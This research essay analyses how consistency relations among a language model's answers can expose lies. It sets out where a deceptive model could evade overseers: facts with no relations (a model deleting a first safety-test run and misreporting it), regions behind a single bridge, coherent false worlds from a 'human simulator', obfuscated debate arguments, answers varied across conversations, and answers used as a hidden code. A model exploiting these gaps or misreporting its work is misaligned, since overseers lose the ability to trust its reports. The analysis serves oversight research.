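*ln n / (√(1 − ε) − √ε)².*

| Share of checks that go wrong (ε) | Relations per question for 0.05 expected misjudgements, with true neighbours | Average degree at the exact-recovery threshold |
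|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 23 |
| 0.2 | 55 | 46 |
| 0.3 | about 140 | 110 |
| 0.4 | about 600 | 456 |

These figures are for 10,000 questions. The last column applies a theorem about very large graphs, so it is only a rough guide at this size. At ε = 0.01, the random graph needs more relations than the simple bound gives, because some questions get very few relations by chance.

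Finding the best-fitting labelling is NP-hard in the worst case, but the overseer doesn't need to solve that case. Hajek and colleagues proved that semidefinite programming, an efficient method that replaces each +1 or −1 label with a vector, works down to the threshold. *Spectral Recovery of Binary Censored Block Models* (2021) shows that a method based on eigenvectors does too.

A check that gives no result does much less harm than one that gives a wrong result. Abbe and colleagues point out that if the bad checks were missing, the graph would only have to stay connected without them. For 10,000 questions, that takes an average of about 10 relations per question at ε = 0.1 and 13 at ε = 0.3, compared with 23 and 110 when the bad checks give wrong results. An overseer who suspects that a check is unreliable should therefore record it as inconclusive.

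The shape of the graph matters more when checks can fail. In Graph A, a ring of single links joins 100 clusters, and about ten of those links appear broken by chance at ε = 0.1. If the number is even, a labelling that switches between true and false at each of these links fits the whole ring. It typically marks more than a third of the clusters as false, even if every answer is true. The relations inside the clusters can't correct this, because they hold whether a cluster is entirely true or entirely false. *Community Recovery in Graphs with Locality* (2016) studies graphs whose measurements mostly connect nearby nodes, as relations within a topic would, and gives fast algorithms that reach the limits for exact recovery.

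Exact recovery can succeed even when few edges join two parts of a graph. Abbe and colleagues prove that it is possible on any graph with enough edge expansion for its degree, but they also give an example with almost no edge expansion where it succeeds, a graph made of two well-connected halves joined by only log n edges. For 10,000 questions that is about nine edges, and at ε = 0.1 the chance that most of them give the wrong result is below one in a thousand.

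### Evidence along a path

Noise severely weakens the method of checking a doubtful answer along a path to an anchor. The overseer can still infer that the answer is true if an even number of relations on the path appear broken, but each check adds a chance of error. If we write a correct check as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the average value of a check is 1 − 2ε. The inference depends on the product of all ℓ checks, whose average is (1 − 2ε)^ℓ, so

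*probability of judging the answer correctly = (1 + (1 − 2ε)^ℓ) / 2.*

| Relations on the path | Correct at ε = 0.01 | Correct at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 4 | 96% | 70% |
| 25 | 80% | 50.2% |
| 50 | 68% | 50.0% |

The distance to an anchor is roughly four relations in Graph B, and the average distance in the square grid is 50. If one check in ten is wrong, a path across the grid is no more reliable than a coin toss.

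Many weak paths can together provide strong evidence. In a random graph with average degree d, about d^ℓ questions lie ℓ steps away. The combined value of independent weak evidence is roughly the number of pieces times the square of their strength, or d^ℓ(1 − 2ε)^(2ℓ) at distance ℓ. This value grows with distance if d(1 − 2ε)² is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less. Hajek and colleagues report the same condition as the proven threshold for recovering labels better than chance when the degree stays constant. The threshold is an average of only 1.6 relations per question at ε = 0.1 and 6.25 at ε = 0.3. But a random graph this sparse leaves a fixed share of questions with no relations at all, so no method can recover every answer.

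### Errors that occur together

These calculations all depend on the checks going wrong independently, but relations about one subject often rely on the same assumption. For example, 20 relations about a test log might all assume that the computer's clock was right. If there is a 1% chance that a wrong clock makes all 20 checks fail, adding more relations that rely on the clock won't bring the chance of misjudgement below 1%.

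Suppose instead that the 20 relations fall into four groups of five, and that the checks in each group are always either all right or all wrong. The overseer then has only four independent checks. At ε = 0.1, the chance of misjudging a true answer is about 5%, compared with less than one in 100,000 if all 20 were independent. Over 10,000 questions, the expected number of misjudgements is about 520 instead of 0.07.

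Weaker correlations also limit how much extra relations help. If every pair of checks has a correlation of 0.1, adding checks never brings the variance in the share that go wrong below a tenth of the variance for a single check. An overseer would often gain more from one relation that rests on a different assumption than from many that share one. Repeating a check helps only if the cause of the error can change between attempts. A rerun may correct a misreading, but a rule with an exception will give the same wrong result every time.

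### Parts that test each other

Random errors are a poor model of an answerer that chooses false answers to support each other. Computer engineers faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when they wanted the parts of a large machine to test each other for faults. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, assumed that a working part always reports correctly on the parts it tests, but a faulty part may report anything.

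In one of their examples, five parts form a ring and each tests the next. If one part is faulty, the part before it reports a fault, the other three working parts report no fault, and the faulty part may report either. A fault report that comes after three reports of no fault in a row therefore identifies the faulty part. But if two parts may be faulty, some patterns of reports could come from either one faulty part or two.

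To identify every faulty part at once when up to t may be faulty, the machine must have at least 2t + 1 parts, each tested by at least t others. If fewer than t parts test some part u, all of those testers could be faulty. Their reports would then be worthless, and u could be either faulty or sound without the total number of faulty parts exceeding t. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, showed that these two conditions are also sufficient if no two parts test each other.

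With 10,000 parts and up to 100 faults, this takes a million tests. Preparata and colleagues found an arrangement that uses only n + 2t − 2 tests, or 10,198 in this case, for an engineer who only needs to find one faulty part and can then replace it and test again.

Random faults are also easier to find than worst-case faults. Lee and Shin (1994) cite a result by Blough and colleagues that slightly more than log n tests on each part are enough to diagnose every part correctly, with a probability that approaches 1 as the machine grows. *Efficient diagnosis of multiprocessor systems under probabilistic models* shows that some arrangements need only slightly more than a fixed number of tests per part. In one simple arrangement, a small group of parts tests all the others. If most of the group works, the majority verdict on every part is right. The method requires that working parts never make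 mistakes. When every check can go wrong, as in the problem Abbe and colleagues studied, the average degree has to grow with log n.

*Diagnosis of Clustered Faults and Wafer Testing* (Huang, Agarwal and Thulasiraman, 1998) describes a way to find faulty chips on a silicon wafer, accepting that a few will be misjudged. The method compares each chip's output with its four neighbours' outputs, groups the chips that agree, and judges a group to be working if it has at least three members. It identified almost all the chips correctly even when far fewer than half worked, and it did better when the faults were clustered. It works because working chips always agree, but two faulty ones rarely produce the same wrong output. A model that has prepared its lies can make them agree, so large groups of consistent answers are weaker evidence of truth.

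### Components of mutual approval

*Corruption Detection on Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2018) models a network of agencies, such as banks or hospitals, that audit their neighbours. Truthful agencies report accurately, but corrupt ones can coordinate and report anything. If more than half of the agencies are truthful and the network is a good enough expander, an investigator can identify with certainty whether each agency is truthful or corrupt, for all but a small fraction δ of them. The required degree depends on δ but not on the size of the network.

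Their proof starts by keeping only the edges between agencies that approve of each other. A truthful agency approves only of truthful neighbours, so no remaining edge joins a truthful agency to a corrupt one. Each connected component is therefore entirely truthful or entirely corrupt.

Expansion then puts most truthful agencies in the same component. The network must have an edge between any set of at least δn nodes and any separate set of at least n/4. If the largest truthful component left out more than δn truthful agencies, the truthful agencies could split into two such sets with no edge between them. So if more than n/2 + δn agencies are truthful, one component contains more than half of all agencies. That component must be truthful, because the corrupt agencies are a minority. Its members' reports classify all their neighbours, which leaves fewer than δn agencies unclassified.

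With a smaller truthful majority, two components may each contain nearly half the network. If every small set also has more neighbours than members, only one of these components can belong to a truthful majority. Working out which one can take exponential time, and Alon and colleagues prove that finding a truthful majority that fits the reports is NP-hard in general.

The constant degree can be large. The expander mixing lemma, a standard result, limits the size of two sets with no edge between them. If they contain shares a and b of the nodes, then

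*ab ≤ (λ/d)² × (1 − a)(1 − b),*

where λ is the largest eigenvalue in absolute size after d. For the best expanders and δ = 1%, this guarantees the edges that the proof needs at a degree of about 1,200. That is a lot for a network of 10,000, but the theorem allows for 4,999 corrupt agencies. Identifying every one of them would take at least 4,999 testers for each agency.

If training has limited the false answers to under 1%, a much lower degree is enough. Alon and colleagues give a simpler argument for networks with few corrupt nodes. By the mixing lemma, it applies to Graph B if λ is at most 2√19. With fewer than 100 corrupt nodes, every component of mutual approval with at least 100 members is truthful, and together these components contain more than 9,800 nodes. Reports from those nodes leave at most 38 nodes unclassified.

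### Small separators

Alon and colleagues also show what goes wrong without expansion. Suppose that removing a small fraction of the nodes breaks the graph into pieces, each containing at most that same fraction of all the nodes. The corrupt party takes over the removed nodes and any one of the pieces. The removed nodes report all their neighbours as corrupt. Nodes in the corrupt piece report each other as truthful and their neighbours outside the piece as corrupt. Nodes in an honest piece do the same, because all their outside neighbours are corrupt. The reports are the same whichever piece is corrupt, so the investigator can't be certain that any node is truthful, even though nearly all of them are.

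In Graph A, the corrupt party could take 199 nodes, or 2% of the graph: one end of each of the 100 links and the remaining 99 nodes of a single cluster. It could also defeat the ring of 10,000 questions with 199 nodes, by taking every hundredth node and all the nodes in one of the stretches between them. In the square grid, 1,336 nodes are enough.

*Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan, 2019) defines the critical number, m(G), as the smallest number of corrupt nodes that can hide every truthful one. For a star with at least four outer nodes, m(G) is 2, because corrupting the centre and any one outer node is enough. The paper proves that corrupting the best separator and one of the pieces it leaves never takes more than 2m(G) nodes. For Graph B, the mixing lemma then implies that m(G) is at least about 1,960.

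The investigator can find a truthful node quickly if at most m(G)/2 nodes are corrupt. They repeatedly remove two neighbours when either calls the other corrupt. Each pair contains at least one corrupt node, so the corrupt nodes run out first, and the largest remaining component is truthful.

Choosing which nodes to corrupt is harder. If the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis holds and P ≠ NP, no efficient method can always find a hiding set within a constant factor of the smallest, although some efficient method can get within a factor of order log n. This hardness result is limited reassurance because it is about worst-case graphs. In Graph A, anyone who sees the clusters can find the attack. Jin and colleagues warn that real networks may have very low critical numbers, and that honest auditors often can't judge their neighbours accurately.

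### From agencies to answers

In these theorems, agencies report on each other, and a corrupt agency can approve of one honest neighbour and denounce another. This can't happen with answers, because a check compares two answers and gives a single result. In a connected graph of exact two-way relations between yes-or-no questions, the only perfect lie is to reverse every answer. Knowing that most answers are true rules that out, so the theorems are unnecessary there.

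The component argument becomes useful when questions have more than two possible answers. Two lies may then agree or contradict each other. For example, a model might say in one answer that the capital of France is Madrid and in another that it is Lyon. The argument still works if relations always hold between two true answers and always fail between a true answer and a false one. Relations that hold then connect only two true answers or two false ones, as mutual approval does. One-way relations don't meet this condition because some lies never break them.

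The attack on Graph A can also be used here, but the 100 false answers at the links would break nearly all of their relations, roughly 2,000 in total. The overseer would know that something was wrong but not which cluster to trust. The overseer could find out by auditing one answer in each cluster.

Random errors are a more serious problem for the component argument. A single faulty check that makes a false answer appear to agree with a true one can merge a false component with the true one. Alon and colleagues left open what happens when truthful nodes sometimes make mistakes. Berman and Pelc, in *Reliable distributed diagnosis for multiprocessor systems with random faults*, solved a related case in which working processors sometimes miss a fault and faulty ones behave maliciously. Their networks need on the order of n log n links, or about log n per processor. Their result also assumes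 that processors fail at random, and a model that chooses where to lie violates that assumption.

A constant degree can therefore be enough to classify almost every answer, but the lie that matters may be among the answers left unclassified. In Graph B, a model could keep its answer to one question unclassified by also giving false answers to all 20 neighbouring questions. This would break as many as 380 other relations, and the overseer would still know which answers were unclassified. If fewer than 100 answers were false, the overseer would have at most 38 unclassified answers to audit directly.

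## Where can a lie stay consistent with everything around it?

A model that chooses where to lie needs only one weak spot in the graph. This may be a question with no relations, a region that a single relation joins to the rest of the graph, or a dense region that has no anchor inside or whose relations take too many resources to evaluate. A model can also give different answers in different conversations while keeping each conversation consistent on its own.

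### Facts with no relations

Suppose a model ran a safety test twice, deleted the first result and reported only the second. If nothing else recorded the first run, the question "How many times did you run the test?" has degree 0, because no other answer depends on it. The model can lie about it without contradicting its other answers or having to change them. Only a direct audit could expose the lie, and it may find no evidence because the model deleted the record.

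The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to make an AI report what it knows. Some entrants suggested rewarding the AI when its answers helped a second AI with another task, since true answers ought to be useful. But according to the center's *ELK prize results* (2022), the first AI could use its answers as a code. When people don't know the answer to a yes-or-no question, they will accept either one, so the AI's choice can carry a message. Thirty such questions could carry any of about a billion messages. Consistency rules make the code harder to use, but some facts, like events on the dark side of the moon, may have no bearing on any other answer and so are "mostly unconstrained by our consistency conditions".

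An overseer can avoid questions that obviously have nothing to do with the task, which takes care of the moon example but not the deleted test result. The Alignment Research Center adds that whenever the evidence can be tampered with, the overseer's observations leave many facts open, including whether any tampering took place. The question the overseer most needs answered may therefore be one of the least constrained.

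### Regions behind a single bridge

Suppose the model ran an experiment on an isolated computer. The overseer can ask 100 questions about the settings, the intermediate results and the final score, and the answers constrain each other closely. But the only record outside the computer is an electricity meter reading, which shows how long the machine ran.

If all the relations are two-way and the questions have yes-or-no answers, a model that invents the whole experiment breaks only one relation, the bridge between the running time and the meter. If one check in ten goes wrong, even an overseer who always tests the bridge will miss the lie 10% of the time. The model could also decline to say how long the experiment ran, which would cut the other 99 questions off from the meter.

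The model has even more room to lie about real experiments, because their results are usually numbers. It can report the true running time, which satisfies the bridge, and invent results that would have taken just as long, so no check fails. A bridge protects the region behind it only to the extent that the answer at its near end determines the others. Small separators have the same weakness on a larger scale, and can hide every honest member of an auditing network.

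### A false world with no anchor inside

Adding more relations doesn't help if a false story satisfies them all. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain how such a story could arise. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for people to follow. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what a camera will show, and another, the reporter, answers questions about what is happening in the vault. People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they know the right answers.

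Two different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. A *direct translator* finds the answer in the predictor's model of the vault and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person who watched the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

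| Question | True answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the video show a diamond? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the camera show the real room? | No | Yes |
| Is the diamond in the vault? | No | Yes |
| Did a thief get in? | Yes | No |

The overseer knows two rules. If the camera shows the real room, the diamond is in the vault if and only if the video shows it. If the diamond is gone, a thief got in. Both columns satisfy both rules. The video is an anchor because the overseer can watch it. But the first answer is the same in both columns, so the overseer can't use the anchor to tell them apart.

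The overseer could add a thousand more questions about the lock, the lighting, the pedestal and the guards, and the human simulator would answer each one as a deceived person would. If that person's beliefs are coherent, they describe a possible world, so the answers satisfy any rule that holds in every possible world. Extra relations among these beliefs only add detail to the false world. To expose it, the overseer needs a fact that contradicts these beliefs, such as the weight on the pedestal, from a source that the thief hasn't also tampered with.

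### Comparing one situation with another

Christiano and colleagues also considered how answers about different situations relate. Suppose the AI considers two nearly identical plans that both involve tampering, but a person could see the tampering in only one. A human simulator would report tampering only in that one, which looks suspicious when the overseer compares the two answers.

One prize-winning proposal used a series of such cases. A robber covers the camera with a screen that shows the diamond in place, and gets faster with every attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator gives similar answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The difficulty is deciding which situations are close enough to compare. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word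 "not" barely changes the text but greatly changes the situation it describes.

Christiano and colleagues give a subtler test that uses probabilities. Suppose some pattern of memory use leads to camera tampering 49% of the time, but people think it harmless. The AI protects the diamond 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about half of these cases. A person who saw it looking safe would think tampering and a successful defence equally likely. A human simulator would therefore report each about 25% of the time, but both together only 0.5% of the time, compared with about 6% if they were independent. The direct translator's answers do not show this negative correlation. The overseer could penalise reporters whose explanations are negatively correlated in this way.

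But a dishonest reporter could learn to pass this test too. It could start with the human simulator's answers, look for suspicious correlations, and adjust the answers until those correlations disappeared. To do this, it must know where human beliefs are wrong. Christiano and colleagues think a model only slightly better than the human one might be enough to find those errors. If the predictor were a trillion times larger than either model, faking consistency would take less computation than translating honestly.

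They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They also call their argument "very far from watertight" and think that some check might yet give honest reporters a large advantage. All of this reasoning about imagined systems shows that consistency doesn't guarantee honesty, but not how often training would produce a human simulator.

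### An argument with one flaw that nobody can find

Sometimes a contradiction exists, but finding it would take too much work. Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe this problem in *Debate update*. In the physics debates for which they devised cross-examination, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false answer without either side knowing where the argument's fatal error was. They called these *obfuscated arguments*.

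A debater can defend a false claim F with a recipe from formal logic. The debater picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second part is wrong. If A is false, the first part is wrong. So exactly one part is wrong, but anyone unsure about A can't tell which. The debater can split each part again in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false.

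We can draw this argument as a tree-shaped question graph. It contains 2,047 claims, including the conclusion and the intermediate claims, and 11 of them are false, forming a chain from the conclusion down to the flawed step. At every split, the two parts imply the claim above them, so all these relations hold. The only contradiction is between the flawed step and the facts. If the overseer checks m of the N steps at random, the chance of finding the flawed one is m/N.

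| Steps in the argument | Chance that 50 random checks find the flaw | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 78% | 61 |
| 1,024 | 5% | 973 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.005% | about 996,000 |

Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. As with direct audits, a few random checks are enough for a robust argument, however long it is.

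A well-known example uses the 617-digit number RSA-2048. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert that each range contains none. Both debaters can run the test, so they know that one of these assertions is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form.

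The physics arguments worried them more, because honest arguments looked much like obfuscated ones. Both were long, and an error in any one of many steps could undermine them. In the examples they drew up, judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step for the honest side to win. Every step in an honest argument is right, but so is nearly every step in an obfuscated one. The honest debater may know from experience that the obfuscated argument's conclusion is wrong but be unable to show this to a judge who lacks that experience.

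### Stopping small doubts from adding up

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that nobody has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate it thinks is wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction in which the estimates are inconsistent between rounds. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimate.

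Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The prover has to pick one and will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover obfuscates again, the next estimate is off by about 0.01. The prover earns very little because it can't point to a large error, so the estimator only has to be as uncertain as the prover.

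Unfortunately, a dishonest estimator can use the same method against a sound argument. Suppose that all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. The estimator says that exactly one is false, with a 10% chance for each. Every estimate is off by only 0.1, but together they imply that the conclusion is certainly false. The honest prover therefore needs an argument in which small errors don't add up to a large one. The paper calls such an argument *ρ-stable*:

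*If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.*

This must hold for every ε, whether the errors occur separately or together. A conclusion that needs all q of its subclaims to be true has ρ = q. With ten subclaims and a 5% chance of error in each, the conclusion could be wrong up to 50% of the time. In the paper's example of a stable conclusion, two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the conclusion is that most do. If there are 600 studies, 400 find it effective, and about 100 of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. That is a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ = 4. With a 5% chance of error in each study, the conclusion is wrong at most 20% of the time.

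A conclusion can depend on one answer and still meet the condition. A conclusion that repeats a single subclaim has ρ = 1, because the debate can go straight to that subclaim. ρ is large when many subclaims could each overturn the conclusion, as in the 1,024-step argument.

Stability also determines how much training is needed. If each of d rounds has q subclaims, picking subclaims at random takes on the order of q^d debates to catch one flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduce this to the order of ρ^d. With ten subclaims per round, three rounds and a ρ of 4, the number of debates falls from about 1,000 to about 64.

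A false argument still loses on average, even if it is unstable. But a true argument can also lose if the only way the prover knows to support it is unstable. Rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one, but this failure would exclude most mathematical proofs, since every step of a proof usually matters. For those, the paper suggests using a proof checker such as Lean.

### What the reply leaves open

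The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in its main theorem. The corrected definition of stability limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability, instead of its probability given the other subclaims, as the original did. No one yet knows whether some other protocol could work without stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the same condition under its older mathematical name, fractional block sensitivity.

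The theorem also assumes a very capable estimator. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, about a billion when q is ten, so the guarantee is useless for a single step that weighs 600 studies. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs one from the true answers, so in practice training would have to find the estimator some other way.

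In *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, the UK AI Security Institute expects most real arguments to include at least one unstable step, such as an initial misreading of the question that could ruin everything that follows. The list uses the earlier definition. Under the corrected one, a single such step does little harm. For example, a conclusion that needs both the right reading and the majority of studies has ρ = 5 instead of 4. Many such steps would still be a problem.

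The institute also asks how an overseer can tell whether pieces of evidence are independent, since an AI might offer many pieces that come from one source. Stability doesn't require independence, but its guarantee is weaker as a result. If 400 supporting studies each had an independent 5% chance of error, about 20 would be wrong, and the chance of 100 being wrong would be negligible. Without independence, the guarantee allows a 20% chance that the conclusion is false.

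The theorem is about averages, so a model could still place one of its few errors where it matters most. This may be the theorem's biggest gap for an overseer worried about one particular lie.

### A different story in each conversation

The discussion so far assumes that the model gives the same false answers in every conversation. A model that changes its answers between conversations can keep each conversation consistent, but the overseer can often catch this by repeating some questions across conversations.

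An overseer who compares the answers to one question at a time can miss a lie. Suppose the overseer wants to know which of three engineers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, approved a change. Each conversation covers only two of them, and the model always says that exactly one of the two approved it, choosing which at random. Every conversation is consistent, and each engineer gets a "yes" half the time whoever else the overseer asks about, so the overseer might put the changing answers down to ordinary variation. But whoever actually approved the change, at least two of the three engineers must have the same true answer, because the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". What the model says must therefore be false for at least one of the three pairs.

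Mathematicians use *sheaves* to study when local descriptions fit together into a whole. A sheaf specifies which descriptions are possible in each region and how each description looks when restricted to a smaller region. If descriptions of several regions agree wherever the regions overlap, they must combine into exactly one description of the whole. For a question graph, each region could be the set of questions in one conversation. *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to scientific models, which may work well in several settings but disagree where those settings meet.

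*Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman, 2024) proposes using sheaf theory to find inconsistencies in laws, court decisions and social media. It compares the problem to the Penrose triangle, a drawing in which each corner looks like a real object but the whole shape is impossible. A language model would first rate how consistent small groups of claims are. Sheaf theory would then combine these ratings into a measure of how inconsistent the claims are as a whole.

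They tested only the first step. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 to rate the consistency of pairs of claims from 0 to 10, and repeated each request 100 times. Version 3.5 sometimes reasoned badly. For example, it rated "the theory of evolution has been conclusively demonstrated" and "the earth is flat" as completely inconsistent because science supports one and rejects the other. Version 4 made no such obvious mistakes.

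A harder test used three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't. Version 4 sometimes gave a lower rating to the first and third claims together, and its explanation for one rating of 5 was that the earth might then need a red sky. Huntsman and colleagues take this to mean that the hidden inconsistency is detectable. But those two claims are consistent with each other, so the lower rating may have come from the model's prior knowledge about the sky. A liar whose story didn't clash with common knowledge might get high ratings for every pair.

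Comparing conversations also has a limit here, because a model could assert all three claims, two per conversation, without ever changing its answer about any of them. Agreement between conversations is enough only if every relation between claims fits inside at least one conversation, so the overseer needs one that covers all three.

Even if the second step worked perfectly, it would only find consistent stories, and there may be several. In one of the paper's examples, five sets of answers satisfy a formula with four true-or-false variables and four rules. An anchor showing that the second variable is false would leave only one set, while one showing that it is true would leave four. Huntsman and colleagues therefore suggest using established facts as "boundary conditions". They also warn that the calculation becomes infeasible if too many claims are connected, and has little information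 to use if too few are.

### Finding the weak regions

An overseer can look for most of these weak spots before asking any questions, as long as the graph includes only relations the overseer can use. Such a graph leaves out relations that take too much work to evaluate. It gives each question a separate node for each conversation it appears in, and joins two copies only if the overseer will compare their answers.

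A minimum cut between each question and the anchors then gives the fewest contradictions a cover-up could leave. A cut of 0 means the model can lie about the question without contradiction, and a cut of 1 means the question is behind a bridge. If some relations are one-way, the cut has to follow their direction, because denying a claim that has only outgoing implications creates no contradiction. The overseer should also check the size of the region each cut separates, since the model may not be able to sustain that many false answers.

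A question's distance from the nearest anchor, counted in relations, is a second warning sign. A search that starts from all the anchors at once finds this distance for every question. Faulty checks make long paths unreliable, so a distant question needs many separate paths or a closer anchor.

Neither measure would reveal the false world in the vault if the overseer treated everything on the video as an anchor, because the region would seem to have hundreds of anchors even though they all depend on one camera. The overseer can find this weakness by grouping anchors by source, removing one group at a time, and recalculating the cuts. If removing the camera's anchors reduces the cut for "Is the diamond in the vault?" to 0, everything the overseer knows about the diamond depends on that camera.

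Adding questions inside a weak region rarely helps. In the earlier example, 20 questions are all related to each other but sit behind a single bridge. With 20 more such questions, a lone lie would leave 39 contradictions instead of 19, but a lie about the whole region would still leave only one. If the overseer turns one of the original 20 questions into an anchor, a lie about any of the others leaves at least 19 contradictions, however many other answers are changed to cover it up. Getting the same protection without a new anchor would take 18 more relations to anchored questions outside the region.

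| Weak spot | What doesn't help | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| No relations | Follow-up questions that only the model can answer | A direct audit, or keeping records from the start |
| Single bridge | More relations inside the region | Relations across the boundary, or an anchor inside |
| False world | More questions that a deceived person would answer the same way | An anchor from an independent source, or comparisons between situations |
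| Costly relations | A longer argument in which every step matters | Separate lines of evidence, so that a few errors can't overturn the conclusion |
| Answers that vary with context | More questions within each conversation | Shared questions, and conversations that cover whole relations |

New anchors help only to the extent that they are independent of the model. Christiano and colleagues recommend setting up many separate sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable AI might find a plan that fools every sensor. If they had to act with little preparation, they would also train several reporters in different ways and treat a plan as suspect if even one reported tampering. A majority vote would be a mistake because most of the reporters might be human simulators that describe the same false world.

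## How dense are the question graphs built for language models?

Researchers have built several question graphs for language models, mostly to make the models more accurate rather than to catch them lying. Published counts let us estimate the degree of most of these graphs. All of them are sparse compared with what lie detection requires, and most consist of many small, separate pieces.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

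Wen and colleagues, whose blog-post annotators were perfectly consistent but often wrong, tested a training method called Internal Coherence Maximization. The method searches for a high-scoring set of true-or-false labels for a few thousand claims, then trains a model on those labels. A set's score is its *mutual predictability*, which measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, minus a penalty for contradictions.

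The method uses only two kinds of relation. The first is that two different answers to the same problem can't both be true. It applies to a data set of 2,560 proposed solutions to maths problems and to TruthfulQA, which has 2,560 proposed answers to questions that people often get wrong. The second is that "A is better than B" excludes "B is better than A". It applies to Alpaca, which has 2,048 comparisons between chatbot responses.

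No relation connects one problem to another, so the graph has at least as many pieces as there are problems. In Alpaca, each piece is a single pair of comparisons, so each comparison has degree 1. If all 2,048 comparisons come in such pairs, and exactly one comparison in each pair is true, 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of labels are free of contradictions. There are no anchors, and the search starts from about eight random labels.

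When Wen and colleagues removed the relations, the results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every comparison the same label. Such labels are easy to predict, but they make A better than B and B better than A. One relation per question is enough to prevent this, because giving every comparison the same label breaks every relation at once. One relation does little to expose a single lie, since a second false label removes the only contradiction.

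Contradictions also have little effect on the score. At the usual starting settings, removing one raises the score about as much as increasing the model's probability for a single label by 4%. Many contradictions therefore remained after the search, so Wen and colleagues added a step that repairs them directly. In the version they used with Claude 4 Sonnet, this step keeps the most confident label in each group of related claims and changes the others to agree with it. If that label is wrong, the repair can make the whole group consistent but wrong.

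Wen and colleagues consider fine-grained relations between examples hard to determine, and they attribute their results mostly to mutual predictability. They think it probably enforces probabilistic relations that simple logical rules miss. In one test that fits this view, they made all the starting labels wrong on TruthfulQA, and accuracy fell only moderately. The explicit relations can't spread corrections from one problem to another, so mutual predictability must have done so.

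Mutual predictability in effect connects every label to every other. But an overseer can't list these connections or check them individually, and they come from the same model the overseer is trying to supervise. Later work has gone further in this direction. The method in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) repeatedly resamples each answer given the others, and it beat Internal Coherence Maximization by a large margin at the same context length. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defines coherence as a joint likelihood of the model's behaviours, which needs no list of relations.

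### Animals and plants

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) built the densest explicit graph, which is also one of the oldest, in *BeliefBank*. They linked statements such as "X is a dog" and "X has a tail" with 1,836 implications and 388 mutual exclusions, such as the rule that nothing is both a dog and a bird. Replacing X with each of 85 animals and plants produced 12,525 facts with known answers.

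*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) reports 601 statements and 4,060 constraints for the same data. That total seems to count each implication in both directions, because 2 × 1,836 + 388 is 4,060. Counting each linked pair once leaves 2,224 relations, or an average degree of about 7.4.

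The reverse implications are less specific. If X has a tail, X must be a dog, a cat or another listed animal with a tail. Kassner and colleagues included these rules because a model could otherwise satisfy every relation by answering no to everything.

No relation connects one animal or plant to another, so the graph has at least 85 separate pieces, with an average of about 147 known facts in each. A model could answer every question about poodles as if a poodle were a pine. Because the same rules apply to every animal and plant, those answers would break no more relations than the true answers about pines do. This lie would change at most about 1% of the answers in the graph.

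The language model in the experiment made honest mistakes, mostly by answering yes to false statements. It answered yes to about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of its yes answers were correct. A program called a constraint solver then changed answers to reduce the number of broken relations, while keeping the model's high-confidence answers where possible. Consistency rose to about 95%, and the F1 score, which combines the 98% and the 54% into one measure of accuracy, rose by 17 points from about 69%.

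The solver worked well when the true answers had more support. The model had answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with many other answers, including that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate". It failed when several weak relations favored a false answer. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver changed this answer because rats have tails and catch mice.

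Kassner and colleagues also briefly tested something close to anchors. After the first tenth of the questions, a person corrected all the wrong answers so far, six on average. The final F1 score and consistency each rose by two points beyond the effect of the corrections themselves.

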